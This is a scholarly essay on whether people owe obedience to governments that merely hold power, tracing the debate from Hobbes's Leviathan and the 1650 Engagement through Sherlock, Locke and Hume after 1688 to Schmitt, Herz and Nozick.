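Hobbes did want to go home, and in September 1649 he wrote to a friend that he was looking after himself in case he could return to England. But he had stated the rule that Hyde and Bramhall disliked before the Commonwealth existed. As Parkin points out, Hobbes said in *De Cive*, his Latin treatise of 1642, that a ruler loses sovereignty once the country has fallen to its enemies and nobody can resist them. His wish to return may help explain why he wrote an English version when he did, but it does not explain why he tied obedience to protection. Bramhall's joke is also not quite fair, because Hobbes required soldiers to stay with a losing king as long as the king's army kept the field and could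 support them.

Sir Robert Filmer objected to the role Hobbes gave consent. In his *Observations* of February 1652, he wrote that nobody he knew had written so well about the rights of sovereigns, but he could not accept Hobbes's account of how they acquire those rights, so he would "praise his building and yet mislike his foundation". Filmer thought that people are born subject to their fathers and so are never free to set up a government by agreement. He also asked why a conqueror should need the submission of the defeated when victory would already have made him sovereign.

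Parkin thinks Filmer was partly trying to show the Commonwealth that Hobbes was a poor ally. Filmer also asked whether conquerors who were still the king's subjects could gain sovereignty at all. But his question about submission is a good one whatever his purpose. If nearly everyone a conqueror controls counts as having submitted, Hobbes could apparently leave submission out and reach much the same result.

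Filmer's second objection supports the opposite reading. Hobbes let people refuse orders that defeated the purpose for which they had submitted, including some orders to fight. Filmer replied that a sovereign whose subjects could refuse to fight would be unable to defend them. He even claimed that a criminal could kill a sovereign who tried to put him in the stocks, since Hobbes allowed people to resist wounds and imprisonment. Filmer exaggerated, but his objection shows that consent mattered in the theory, because Hobbes worked out the limits of obedience by asking what a person could have meant to promise.

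### A thousand gentlemen

Hobbes made two statements about the effect or purpose of *Leviathan*, and historians have sometimes confused their dates. In the better known, he said that the book had "framed the minds of a thousand gentlemen to a conscientious obedience to present government", when they would otherwise have wavered. McCarthy (2023), in *Hobbes and Ecclesiastical Politics in the Conjuncture of the English Revolution*, places this remark in the 1660s, after Charles II had regained the throne. But it comes from Hobbes's *Six lessons to the professors of the mathematiques* of 1656, when Cromwell was Lord Protector, so the "present government" was Cromwell's.

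The *Six lessons* answered two Oxford professors, John Wallis and Seth Ward, and came out as part of a larger volume, according to the catalogue of the Grub Street Project. The professors had attacked Hobbes's geometry and mocked him for wanting the universities to teach his philosophy. Bejan (2010) explains in *Teaching the Leviathan* that Hobbes defended this wish by blaming the civil war on false doctrines that ministers and gentlemen had learned at university. He cited the thousand gentlemen as evidence that *Leviathan* taught people to obey.

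The figure was weak evidence. Parkin takes it as a hint that the print run was about a thousand copies, but he also finds that the book sold slowly. A Newcastle bookseller seems to have still had copies in 1658, and Samuel Pepys could have bought a new one in 1668. Unless many people read each copy, Hobbes may have been treating the number of copies printed as the number of people persuaded.

By 1662 the monarchy was back, and Wallis accused Hobbes of having written *Leviathan* in defence of "Oliver's Title" and of basing the right to govern on strength alone. Hobbes replied in *Considerations upon the Reputation, Loyalty, Manners, & Religion, of Thomas Hobbes* that Cromwell had been only a general when the book came out and had no title to defend. He said he had written the book for royalists who had done all they could for the king and then had to "compound" with Parliament, paying to keep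 their estates and promising obedience. Hobbes held that they could lawfully make this promise and, having made it, could not lawfully take up arms against the victors.

The thousand gentlemen of 1656 may well have included these royalists, so both statements can be true. Hobbes stressed whatever suited the government of the day. He is harder to believe when he says in the same work that he had no desire to return to England while he was writing, since his letter of 1649 suggests otherwise.

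Hobbes's defence of the royalists supports the view that duty rests on consent, because they had made an actual promise. He compared them with a soldier who accepts quarter on condition of obedience and may not then murder the man who spared him. He also said that none of the bishops had followed the king out of the country, and that they had lived quietly under the protection of Parliament and then of Cromwell, but that nobody should call them defenders of Parliament's title or Cromwell's. A person could therefore accept a government's protection, and even owe it obedience, while believing that it had no right to rule.

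But Hobbes added a problematic exception, saying that only people who had first done their utmost for the king were at liberty to submit. Parliament's supporters could not complain that they lacked the king's protection, because they had destroyed it, just as a creditor who robs his debtor cannot complain that the debtor does not pay. Hobbes admitted that he had left this exception out of the closing section of *Leviathan*, and said it was too obvious to need stating.

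Taken literally, the exception means that the Commonwealth could gain the obedience of the royalists it had defeated, while the men who had fought for it still owed obedience to the king. The same garrisons protected both groups, so if protection alone created the duty, both would have owed obedience to the Commonwealth. But Hobbes was defending himself in 1662 against a man who had deciphered royalist letters for Parliament, and he had good reason to make *Leviathan* sound as useless as possible to such men. His answer is therefore not a reliable guide to what he thought in 1651.

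### Was Leviathan a defence of the Engagement?

The historian Quentin Skinner revived the comparison between Hobbes and the pamphleteers in essays of 1966 and 1972. According to *Conquest and consent* (Skinner, 2012), a revised version of the second essay, the Commonwealth needed a theory that moderate Presbyterians and even royalists would find familiar, and that would justify obeying a government that had nothing but power. Skinner argued that Ascham, Nedham and others supplied this theory, and that Hobbes gave the most systematic version of it.

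The dates support Skinner. Hobbes seems to have begun *Leviathan* in late 1649, when the Rump was extending the Engagement to more and more people, and he said in the book that he was correcting recent English works on the subject. Skinner also argued that Hobbes had more influence at the time than his later notoriety suggests, but the evidence for this is thinner. *Theory in Practice* objects that the writers Skinner cited for Hobbes's popularity all wrote after 1665, so they cannot show how people regarded him in the early 1650s.

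Glenn Burgess distinguished Hobbes more sharply from the pamphleteers. He had already stressed that Ascham and Nedham were not secular thinkers. For anyone who argues from providence, a victory may itself show whom God wants people to obey, whereas Hobbes also required an act by the subject. In a later article, which *Theory in Practice* quotes, Burgess called *Leviathan* "at best extremely tepid" towards the theory behind the Engagement.

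Parkin thinks Hobbes wrote the closing section partly to distance himself from his new admirers. Hobbes had finished thirty-seven chapters by May 1650. In June Charles II sailed for Scotland to renew the war, and Nedham was soon using extracts from Hobbes's earlier work to support the claim that conquest gives a right to rule. Hobbes answered with his rules about consent and about soldiers still in the field. *Hobbes smashes Cromwell*, a conference paper, reports a related argument by the historian Johann Sommerville that, because royalists were still fighting in Ireland until 1650 and in Scotland until 1651, a theory that tied obedience to protection did not have to favour Cromwell.

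That is true of the soldiers, but most people in England were civilians living among the Commonwealth's garrisons, and Hobbes's rule allowed them to submit. The closing section therefore offered the Commonwealth considerable support, even if Hobbes did not write it as propaganda.

Jeffrey Collins argued in *The Allegiance of Thomas Hobbes* (2005) that Hobbes went beyond accepting the new rulers and actively sympathised with Cromwell and the Independents, the religious party that wanted self-governing congregations. Collins thought the reason was religious, since Hobbes wanted the state to control the Church, while bishops and Presbyterians both claimed a spiritual authority of their own. The main evidence is a passage in chapter 47 of *Leviathan* that seems to favour the Independents. *Empire, conscience, and another independency in Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan* (2025) returns to this passage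 and notes that Hobbes was an unlikely ally for people who opposed both royalism and state power over conscience.

Even if Collins is right about Hobbes's sympathies, they do not settle what creates the duty to obey. Hobbes could have preferred a government because it kept the clergy in order, or written Leviathan in order to come home, and still believed that he owed the government obedience only because he had promised it.

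### Consent that a protector can presume

Several recent interpreters deny that Hobbes was a de facto theorist. They can cite chapter 40 of *Leviathan*, where he says that a ruler's authority is "grounded on the consent of the people and their promise to obey him" (quoted in Bejan). Brito Vieira argues that Hobbes borrowed the de facto writers' favourite formula, protection in return for obedience, mostly as "window-dressing". In her view, consent creates the duty to obey even after a conquest, although that consent is "presumed from the ongoing exchange of benefits".

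The word "presumed" raises Filmer's question again. If receiving protection and obeying in return are enough to show consent, then everyone who does both has consented. A theory based on that exchange rather than on consent would apply to the same people.

Meier (2018), in *Democratic Tendencies in Hobbes's Leviathan*, defends Hobbes differently, by distinguishing the authority of the sovereign's office from the power of whoever holds it. She argues that by protection Hobbes meant political equality and guaranteed rights for all subjects. If so, a conqueror who merely kept order would not fully protect people, and they might owe him nothing. But Hobbes made sovereigns answerable to God alone for how well they looked after the people. Meier's account may describe what he thought a good sovereign should provide, but it is hard to turn this into a condition that would let subjects withdraw their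 obedience.

Kinch Hoekstra's 2004 essay, "The *de facto* Turn in Hobbes's Political Philosophy", offers a way to reconcile the evidence on both sides. On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes thought there is no duty without consent, but attributed consent to people living under a power able to protect them. This explains the passage about the abandoned infant, where Hobbes must have been attributing the promise to the child.

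The table compares three accounts of the duty to obey with what Hobbes said about particular people. "Actual submission" here means an act done with the intention of accepting a ruler.

| Person | If protection alone creates the duty | If only actual submission does | If consent can be attributed | What Hobbes said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in chains whose captor feeds and guards him | Bound | Not bound | Not bound, because he has no liberty to submit | Not bound |
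| Someone living secretly under a conqueror | Bound | Not bound | Not bound, because he has given no sign | Not bound |
| Someone living openly whom nobody has asked for a promise | Bound | Bound only if he meant to submit | Bound | Bound |
| Someone living openly who has refused to promise | Bound | Not bound | Bound, unless his refusal outweighs the sign | Unclear |

The first two cases rule out protection alone as the basis of the duty. A garrison that keeps out robbers protects the man hiding in an attic as well as his neighbours, yet Hobbes thought the man had no duty to obey. The third case rules out actual submission as a requirement, because Hobbes took the way of life of the man in that case as a promise, whatever he meant by it. Attributed consent fits all three cases and is the best reading of what Hobbes wrote.

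It is much weaker as an explanation of why people should obey. Suppose the armed company running the town posts a notice saying that anyone who opens a shop on Monday thereby promises to obey it. The baker opens on Monday because she always does and she needs the money. The company cannot infer from this that she accepts its rule, since she would have opened without the notice. She could avoid making the "promise" only by giving up her living.

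Hobbes could reply that the baker has every reason to want peace and a protector, so it is fair to assume she agrees to the terms. But having a good reason to agree is different from agreeing. A man with a house beside a river may have every reason to buy flood insurance, but the insurer cannot bill him until he buys it. If the baker should obey because obedience keeps the peace, then her need for peace creates the duty, and calling that need consent adds nothing.

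Attributed consent still makes a difference in some cases. It gives a government no claim on people it keeps in chains, and it limits what the government can demand of everyone else, because Hobbes would not suppose that anyone had promised to kill himself. But for the ordinary resident of a conquered town, it adds very little to the fact that the government holds power.

The hardest case is the man who lives openly under a government but refuses to promise obedience, and the Engagement produced many such men. Hobbes's example of a tacit promise concerns someone whom the government never asked for an explicit one. If an open refusal cancels the consent implied by living openly, then the ministers who offered to live peaceably but would not sign had no duty to obey, and on Hobbes's principles the Commonwealth could treat them as enemies. If it does not, they were already subjects, and the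 Commonwealth was asking them for a promise that, by Hobbes's reckoning, they had made by continuing to live openly under its rule.

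## The same dispute after 1688: Sherlock, Locke and Hume

Less than forty years after *Leviathan*, the English again had to decide whether a new government could claim the loyalty they had sworn to an old one. In November 1688 William of Orange, the Dutch husband of James II's Protestant daughter Mary, landed in England with an army. *The Struggle for Sovereignty* (Malcolm 1999) describes how the Catholic James tore up the writs for a new Parliament and threw the Great Seal into the Thames as he fled, hoping to make government impossible without him. His army dissolved without a battle. An elected Convention, which no king had summoned, resolved that he had abdicated, and in February 1689 it gave the throne to William and Mary.

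James II was alive in France, and most office-holders and clergy had sworn allegiance to him. They now had to swear a new oath to William and Mary. *A Discourse concerning the Signification of Allegiance* quotes its promise to "be faithful, and bear true Allegiance". Unlike the 1606 oath to James I, it did not call the monarchs rightful or lawful, so a man could take it while doubting their title. About four hundred clergy, including the Archbishop of Canterbury, still refused and lost their posts. They became known as nonjurors, from the Latin for "not swearing".

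In 1689 a London bookseller reissued Anthony Ascham's book of 1648 as *A seasonable discourse*. The long new title kept his four questions and added "especially in the case of a king deserting his kingdoms". Ascham had argued that an oath to a ruler binds only while that ruler keeps possession. This suited James II's case rather well, because a king who leaves has a weaker grievance than one whom his enemies drive out. But James landed in Ireland in March 1689 and had an army there until William beat him at the Boyne in July 1690, so for more than a year nobody could be sure that he had lost for good.

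According to Malcolm, William's circle chose to rest his claim on de facto kingship because both Whigs and Tories could accept it, though neither could like it much. The Whigs, who had tried to keep James from the throne, wanted a king who answered to the nation, not one whom people obeyed because he had taken power. The Tories believed in strict hereditary succession, which William had plainly broken.

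### The statute of 1495

Defenders of the oath could also cite an English law, *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*, which Parliament passed while Henry VII, who had won his crown in battle, faced several rivals for it. The Act provided that nobody who served the king "for the tyme being" in his wars should suffer for treason or lose land or goods because of it, whoever won the battle. It also declared any later Act to the contrary void. Henry had himself punished men for fighting for Richard III, so he was offering his own supporters a protection he had denied to Richard's.

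The phrase "for the tyme being" seemed to cover any king in possession, and the lawyer Sir Edward Coke had read the law of treason in the same way. Cannon, in *De facto Act*, is more cautious. He points out that the statute does not distinguish between kings de facto and de jure, and doubts that it comforted anyone, since a later Parliament could repeal it. One nonjuring writer argued that the statute had never worked. In 1553 the Duke of Northumberland led an army for Lady Jane Grey with a warrant under the Great Seal, but he was still condemned as a traitor when Mary I won the throne.

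Even on Coke's reading, the statute gives the oath limited support. Its main provision protects people from punishment for serving a king, which does not imply that they had a duty to serve him. The preamble goes further and describes fighting for the king as the subjects' "true dutie". But James was the king for the time being in November 1688, so if the preamble stated the law, the officers who deserted him for William had broken it.

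### Sherlock: God's authority follows settled power

William Sherlock was the best-known clergyman to change his mind. He was Master of the Temple, the lawyers' church in London, and had preached that subjects must never resist their king. He refused the oath in 1689 but took it in August 1690. His enemies said he changed his mind because William had won the Battle of the Boyne. Sherlock said he was persuaded by the church canons of 1606 known as Bishop Overall's Convocation Book, which the nonjurors had just printed because they thought it would help them. The book condemned rebellion, but it also taught that once a government founded on rebellion was "throughly settled", it had God's authority and people must obey it.

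In *The Case of the Allegiance Due* (1691), Sherlock offered to prove that people owed William and Mary allegiance even if the revolution had been illegal. Rous had made the same concession about the new government in 1649. Sherlock's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. All authority to govern comes from God, who gives it to particular people.
2. In ancient Israel God named kings through prophets. Now he sets them up and removes them only by providence, which puts power into their hands or takes it away.
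3. Anyone settled on a throne therefore has God's authority, however he got there.
4. Human law may say that someone else ought to be king. Subjects must respect that law when they set up a king, but it does not limit God.
5. A country has only one king at a time, and people owe allegiance to the man who is king, not to the man who ought to be.
6. They therefore owe it to the settled ruler, and their oath to his predecessor has lapsed, because "though the Man is in being still, the King is gone".

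The argument depends mainly on the third step. Edward Gee had answered it in advance by distinguishing what God allows from what he commands. Sherlock replied that God may merely permit a usurper's wickedness, but that nobody can have God's authority unless God gives it. He added that if some kings ruled by God's appointment and others only by his permission, subjects could never tell which ones to obey. That would be a difficulty for subjects, but it does not prove that God appoints every king.

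*An Examination of the Arguments Drawn from Scripture and Reason* (1691), by a writer who refused the oath, attacked this step with two examples. In the Bible, Job says that the Lord has taken away his oxen, but nobody infers that the raiders who drove them off had God's authority to keep them. The second example used Sherlock's own statement that a father is the only natural prince. If Noah's son Ham overthrew him and told the other sons to swear to fight their father if he tried to recover his place, Sherlock's principles would require them to swear, because Noah would have only a natural right and Ham would have a divine one.

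Sherlock answered the objection about thieves by arguing that Scripture says God disposes of kingdoms but nowhere says that robbers have God's authority. This distinguishes seizing a crown from stealing a purse, but only for readers who accept his interpretation of Romans 13 and the Book of Daniel. It also doesn't address the case of Noah's other sons.

### How settled is settled?

Sherlock thought that subjects' duty to a new ruler grew with his control. While the old king still had an army that might win, subjects of the new king should keep the peace, pay taxes, call him king and pray for him. They owed the new king full allegiance once the old one could return only by conquering the country with foreign troops. Sherlock was more careful than Rous, who had thought a government settled as soon as the courts were open.

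But if people must obey any settled power, the royalists whom Sherlock's Church honoured for defying the Rump and Cromwell had apparently resisted God. Sherlock replied that those governments had never been settled. They kept changing their form, and the nation had never accepted them by any public act, whereas a Convention representing the nation had accepted William and Mary. This reply makes consent part of the test of settlement. If the Rump lacked God's authority because the nation had not agreed to it, power was not enough, and Sherlock had conceded a good part of Gee's case.

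*Their Present Majesties Government Proved to Be Throughly Settled* (1691), a tract that Malcolm reprints, concedes the rest. She follows the usual attribution to Sherlock, though the tract refers to "the Learned Dr. Sherlock" as someone else and corrects him. It says that all sovereignty is "founded in submission". The people a conqueror defeats are only his prisoners until they, or representatives they have freely chosen, accept him as their ruler. Before then, they may take up arms as soon as they escape him.

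One defence of Sherlock, meant to clear him of following Hobbes, came very close to what Hobbes had written about captives. Sherlock's critics had made the charge because Hobbes also held that a subject's duty ends when the sovereign can no longer protect him. Sherlock answered that Hobbes thought power alone gave a right to rule, while he himself thought power was only "a certain sign to us" that God had given the right. But if that sign is never wrong, a subject deciding whom to obey would choose the same ruler on either view.

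Sherlock did differ from Hobbes, though not in the way he claimed. Hobbes required the conquered to submit before they owed any obedience, and Sherlock did not. Sherlock also denied that protection and allegiance depend on each other. In his view, a king who oppresses his subjects instead of protecting them keeps his claim to their obedience until he can no longer govern. Sherlock's de facto theory therefore lacks the protection argument and is harsher than Hobbes's.

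Sherlock's better argument does not depend on providence. Robert Sanderson had allowed people to obey a usurper's useful laws, and even to administer justice under him, so long as they did not acknowledge his authority. Sherlock objected that a judge who hangs a man without authority is a murderer, so anyone who wants the courts to stay open must grant that the government has authority to run them. He added that if everybody did what the nonjurors thought was their duty, and refused to swear allegiance to a ruler who could compel them, he would have to kill, imprison or deport the whole nation. Sherlock concluded that a rule cannot be a duty if it would destroy society when everybody followed it.

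The point about judges is strong against Sanderson and Gee, who wanted the benefits of government from people with no right to govern. The other point is weaker, because the ruler would be causing the destruction and could prevent it by no longer requiring the oath. At most it shows that people may swear when refusal would be ruinous, whereas Sherlock wanted to show that they must.

### Locke: force gives no title

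John Locke supported the same king but reached the opposite conclusion about power. He published his *Two Treatises of Government* anonymously late in 1689, and said in the preface that he hoped to make good William's title "in the consent of the people". He had probably written most of the work some years earlier, so he was not answering Sherlock. But in the chapters on conquest and usurpation in the *Second Treatise*, he denied almost everything that defenders of de facto power had said since 1649.

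Chapter 16 begins with conquest in an unjust war. Locke supposes that a robber breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal a deed handing over his estate. The deed gives the robber no title to the estate, and Locke says an unjust conquest gives the conqueror none either. He thinks the crime is just as great when a king commits it, and the only difference is that the king is too strong for the courts to punish.

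Locke held that a conqueror with a just cause gains much less than people had supposed. Such a conqueror gains power over the lives of those who fought in the unjust war against him, but none over people who took no part, his own followers, or his enemies' children. He may take property only to repair the damage he has suffered, and not so much that innocent families starve. These limits ruled out one popular defence of the revolution. Zachary Taylor, a Lancashire vicar whose tract Malcolm reprints, had argued that William had a just cause of war because James would not satisfy him that the newborn Prince of Wales was really James's son. On Locke's principles, even a just war against James would have given William no authority over the English who took no part in it.

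Locke says that the promises a conqueror obtains afterwards "bind not at all" if they are extorted by force without right. A man who takes my horse by force must return it at once, and a man who forces a promise from me must likewise release me from it. It makes no difference that I spoke the words myself, just as it makes no difference that I handed over my purse myself when a thief pointed a pistol at me.

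Chapter 17 applies this to usurpers. Usurpation is a kind of domestic conquest, except that a usurper can never have right on his side, since he has by definition taken what belongs to someone else. Neither he nor his heirs can have a title until the people "are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented". The passage of time does not create a title, and Locke thought that Greek Christians could justly throw off Turkish rule although their ancestors had submitted to it centuries before.

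Hobbes held that promises made from fear are binding. Locke can accept that fear alone does not void a promise, but on his account a promise is void if the person who receives it caused the danger and had no right to.

Hobbes recognised no such wrong where there is no common power, so the disagreement about promises is really about whether people have rights before they have governments. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to rob a stranger on a desert island has reason to side with Locke.

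There is still something to say for Hobbes. If extorted promises never bind, and everybody knows it, a victor has no reason to accept one and may kill prisoners he would otherwise have released. Defeated people are therefore better off if victors can rely on their word. This is a good reason for a prisoner to pay his ransom, or for a soldier freed on condition that he stops fighting to keep that condition. But it doesn't show that either man owes the victor lifelong obedience, still less that his children do.

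Locke's standard is hard for any government to meet, including the one he was defending. A small electorate had chosen the Convention, William's troops were in London while it sat, and clergy who refused the oath of allegiance lost their livings. Gee had said of the Engagement that a government with the people's consent would not need to make them sign anything. Locke could answer that the Convention had consented on the people's behalf and that the oath only acknowledged this, but that does not explain how the Convention's decision could bind people who had no vote.

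Locke relied on tacit consent for ordinary subjects. In chapter 8 he says that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to obey it while he is there, even if he is only "travelling freely on the highway". On its own, this condition is as easy to meet as Hobbes's rule about living openly under a conqueror, and a usurper's subjects would meet it too by using the roads. Locke avoids that result in chapter 17 by requiring that people be free to refuse, so tacit consent can create a duty only where staying is a real choice.

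### Hume: the sleeper on the ship

David Hume denied that staying in one's country was a real choice for most people. In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Remaining on the ship would not show that the man consented to the captain's authority.

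The example works against Hobbes as well as Locke, because both had treated staying put as a sign of agreement. Hume also argued from history that nearly every government on record had begun in usurpation or conquest. Even in 1689, he said, a majority of some seven hundred men had settled the succession for nearly ten million. If only consent could create a duty to obey, hardly anyone had ever had one. Locke might accept this and conclude that most governments had no right to obedience. Hume thought that conclusion absurd, since people everywhere believe that they owe allegiance and almost nobody believes that it comes from a promise.

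Hume's own explanation, first given in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), starts from what government is for. People in a large society cannot live safely or trade with strangers unless someone enforces the rules, and no one can enforce them unless people generally obey. They have a duty of allegiance because everyone has an interest in the security that it makes possible. Promises rest on the same kind of interest, because people could not cooperate if nobody kept them. Deriving allegiance from a promise is therefore pointless. Someone who is told to obey because he promised can ask why he should keep his promises. The answer is that society could not otherwise survive, which is already a reason to obey without any promise.

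Because the duty comes from this interest, it ends when the interest does. If a ruler becomes so oppressive that people would be safer without him, they no longer have to submit. Sherlock had denied this, and Hobbes had allowed it only for people whom the sovereign could not protect or was trying to kill. Hume thought such cases would be rare. He believed that rebellion usually does more harm than the misrule it is meant to end, and that people should resort to it only against extreme tyranny.

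A general interest in having some government does not determine which government to obey. Rous had left the same question open in his example of the ship. Hume answered it with five grounds on which people attach their allegiance to a particular ruler.

| Ground | How it supports a ruler's claim |
|---|---|
| Long possession | People grow used to a form of government or a royal family over generations. Hume thought this the strongest ground, and the source of nearly every established title. |
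| Present possession | Where nobody has a claim from long possession, people should accept whoever is in power. |
| Conquest | This resembles present possession, but people admire conquerors and detest usurpers. |
| Succession | People expect a son to follow his father, even where the father had not ruled for long. |
| Positive law | A legislature may settle the form of government and who comes next. |

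These are more like the rule that traffic keeps to one side of the road than proof that a ruler deserves power. Everybody is safer if people agree on whom to obey, and they can agree more easily on something visible, such as who has reigned for years or whose son he is, than on who would govern best. Hume therefore advised people to submit to the government they find in their country "without enquiring too curiously into its origin and first establishment". Conquest fits this account least well, because people's admiration for conquerors may explain why they obey them but doesn't give them a reason to.

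### Does Hume repair de facto theory or replace it?

In practice Hume agrees with the de facto writers on much. He accepts that a government that began in a crime can acquire a claim to obedience, he discourages people from examining rulers' titles, and he thinks what matters is whether government keeps people secure. He also has an answer to Gee's question about what obliges people to obey if possession alone does not. Hume thinks the public interest in security obliges them, and that possession matters because it helps them settle on one ruler.

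But Hume gives a different reason for obeying. Subjects should obey because everybody depends on a practice of obedience, which happens to have settled on the current ruler, and not because they owe the ruler anything in return for protection. This is closest to Rous's argument from confusion, but Hume drops the appeal to St Paul and better explains why one ruler has a stronger claim than another.

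A week after the armed company drove out the mayor, Rous would tell the residents to obey it if it had opened the courts. Hume would say the company had a weak claim, because it had only present possession, while the mayor had the law and a long line of predecessors on his side. The residents would have little more than a reason to keep the peace. Sixty years later, when every contract and appointment in town depends on the company's rule and nobody remembers the mayor, its claim would be as good as most governments'. Hume therefore keeps the idea that power can turn into authority, but thinks this usually takes time.

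Hume's theory has a difficulty that the consent theories avoid. If one man quietly ignores the government, society will survive, so it is unclear why the public interest requires him to obey. Hume would say that the benefit comes from people following a general rule, which would collapse if everyone made exceptions for themselves. That explains why people in general should obey, but it does not quite explain what is wrong with one exception that nobody notices.

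It also gives the least guidance when people most need it. Hume admitted that when the five grounds conflict, soldiers are more likely than lawyers and philosophers to decide the question. The grounds conflicted in 1689, when James had the claim of succession and William had possession and an Act of the Convention. Writing half a century later, Hume judged William's title sound, partly because three more monarchs had since reigned under it. He remarked that princes often seem to acquire a right from their successors as well as from their ancestors. A clergyman with a few months to decide about the oath could not know who William's successors would be.

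## The twentieth century: states that cannot protect and protectors who create the threat

Hume thought that a government's claim to obedience usually took time to grow. Carl Schmitt, a conservative German jurist, went back to Hobbes in 1932, when the German republic was thirteen years old and its parties had private armies. He argued that every claim to obedience, old or new, depends on protection.

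### Schmitt: protection and the choice of enemies

Schmitt argued in *The Concept of the Political* that the mark of politics is the division of people into friends and enemies. He meant by an enemy a group that one's own group might have to fight. Its members need not be wicked, and doing business with them may even be profitable. The state makes this division for a people, and can therefore call on them to kill and to be ready to die.

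Schmitt predicted that if a people preferred to avoid such risks, another people would defend it against foreign enemies and take over its government. "The protector then decides who the enemy is". He saw the same relation of protection and obedience between lords and vassals, between patrons and clients, and inside weak states. If organised parties protect their members better than the state does, each citizen "knows whom he has to obey". Schmitt summarised the principle as *protego ergo obligo*, "I protect, therefore I oblige", and gave it the place in the theory of the state that "I think, therefore I am" has in Descartes.

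Schmitt's examples make it plausible that people who depend on a protector usually end up obeying him, but they don't show that these people have a duty to obey. Schmitt also could not easily argue for such a duty, because he held that no norm or ideal gives anyone a right to dispose of other people's lives. If no norm can justify the state in demanding that its subjects die, it is hard to see what could oblige them to comply.

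Schmitt cited Hobbes as his authority, but he changed what the state protects. Hobbes started from each person's wish to stay alive, which limited what his sovereign could demand. Schmitt was concerned with the survival of a people and its way of life, for which the state may sacrifice its members' lives. He also left out the promise on which Hobbes based the duty to obey.

A government could use this theory against its own citizens. Schmitt said that in a crisis the state must also identify its enemies at home, and he gave outlawry and banishment as examples of how states had done so. A government with this power can decide whom to protect. It can name some of its citizens as the danger, withdraw its protection from them, and demand obedience from everyone else in return for safety. Schmitt later supported the Nazi regime, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* gives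 his involvement with it as the main reason the value of his work is disputed.

John Herz, a German Jewish refugee, was an early critic of Schmitt. He published a book on Nazi international law in 1938 under a false name, to protect his family in Germany. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, quotes Herz's complaint that in Schmitt's work "Everything remains floating in uncertainty and vagueness", because Schmitt would not say what makes one group another's enemy. That vagueness suits a ruler, who can then decide who the enemy is.

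### Herz: the bomb and the basic protective unit

Schmitt had assumed that some state would always be able to protect people. Herz, who became a political scientist in the United States, came to doubt this. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he called the nation-state the "basic protective unit" of international politics and said its meaning and function had become doubtful.

Herz argued from history. Castles and walled towns had protected people until gunpowder made the walls useless. Larger states then took over that protection, with fortified frontiers and standing armies. Herz called this defended border the state's "hard shell" and credited the philosopher Leibniz with seeing that sovereignty depended on it. For Leibniz, a sovereign could force his subjects to obey, could himself be forced only by war, and had no superior with the right to keep a garrison on his land.

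Blockades, propaganda and bombing aircraft had already cracked the shell by 1945. Nuclear weapons, as Stirk summarises Herz's view, bypassed it. An invader had once needed to beat an army before he could destroy the cities behind it, but a state with nuclear missiles could destroy the cities without beating the army first. Samuel Johnson had foreseen something of the kind in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that walls, mountains and seas would be no security against an army "sailing through the clouds".

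Herz also believed that, in the long run, people accept whatever authority can protect them. If that is right, citizens who understood that their nation-state could not protect them would gradually transfer their loyalty to something larger, much as their ancestors had transferred it from the local lord to the king. Herz was predicting where loyalty would go, but combined with Hobbes's rule that the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect, his argument implies that these citizens already have no duty to obey their states.

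1. Subjects owe obedience only while their state can protect them.
2. No state can protect its subjects from a nuclear attack.
3. Therefore nobody within range owes obedience to any state.

Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion. The usual reply is that there are different kinds of protection, and a government with no defence against missiles can still catch burglars and run courts. A Londoner who renounced the British government in 1957 would have been no safer from Soviet bombers and much less safe from his neighbours. Hobbes released people from their duty to obey when a final defeat left them to protect themselves, and the Londoner was not in that position.

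But if the duty to obey rests on protection, a gap in that protection should affect what the state can ask. The state as Schmitt described it claimed the right to demand its members' lives. A conscript in 1914 could believe he was protecting his family from the enemy, but in a nuclear war he would not be protecting them. Herz wrote that the victims of the bomb, like those of Hitler's death camps, had lost even a minimum chance of surviving by defending themselves. Protection is therefore a weaker argument for compulsory military service than for obeying the laws against burglary.

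A government might reply that it protects people by deterrence, since the enemy won't attack if it expects to be destroyed in return. This can work, just as the fear of punishment deters burglars. Herz worried that deterrence required each side to guess what the other believed about its own beliefs, and so on without end, until "no sane calculations" were possible. Being safe is also different from being protected. An American in the Cold War was safe partly because the Soviet leaders chose not to fire, but nobody thinks he owed them obedience for it.

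Eleven years later, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took some of this back. According to Stirk, he called the earlier essay somewhat rash and pointed to signs of a "new territoriality". One was that long-range missiles had made foreign military bases less important, so fewer countries needed a superpower's garrison on their soil. He was not confident this would last. He feared it was almost too late for states to recover, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than a higher authority able to protect everyone.

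By then people had lived with the threat of nuclear war for more than twenty years and remained loyal to their governments. They may not have understood the danger, or they may have had no better protector to turn to. Loyalty may instead depend on things other than protection from attack. Herz himself observed in 1978 that Western states had gained legitimacy by looking after their citizens' welfare.

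### Nozick: how a protection business becomes a state

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a state could exist without violating anyone's rights. In the late 1960s he had a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist. As Eric Mack recounts in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Rothbard held that even a state limited to protecting people's rights would have to violate those rights to exist. Nozick's book describes how such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

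Like Locke, he began with people who have rights but no government. Each may defend himself and punish anyone who wrongs him, but people are bad judges in their own cases, and feuds follow. People form associations whose members come to one another's aid. These are inconvenient, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome member can drag the rest into his disputes. Entrepreneurs therefore begin to sell protection, with paid guards and a procedure for deciding who is right.

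At first several agencies compete in the same area. When their clients quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is to blame, Nozick thought one of three things would happen. One agency may keep winning the fights, in which case the other's clients will switch to it. Each may win close to its own headquarters, so that clients move house or change agency until a border forms. Or they may be evenly matched and agree to accept the rulings of a common court, because constant fighting is expensive. In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system. The second-best agency is little use in a dispute with a client of the best, so people have less reason to settle for it than for the second-best bread. Nozick compared the result to money, which came into use without anybody agreeing to invent it.

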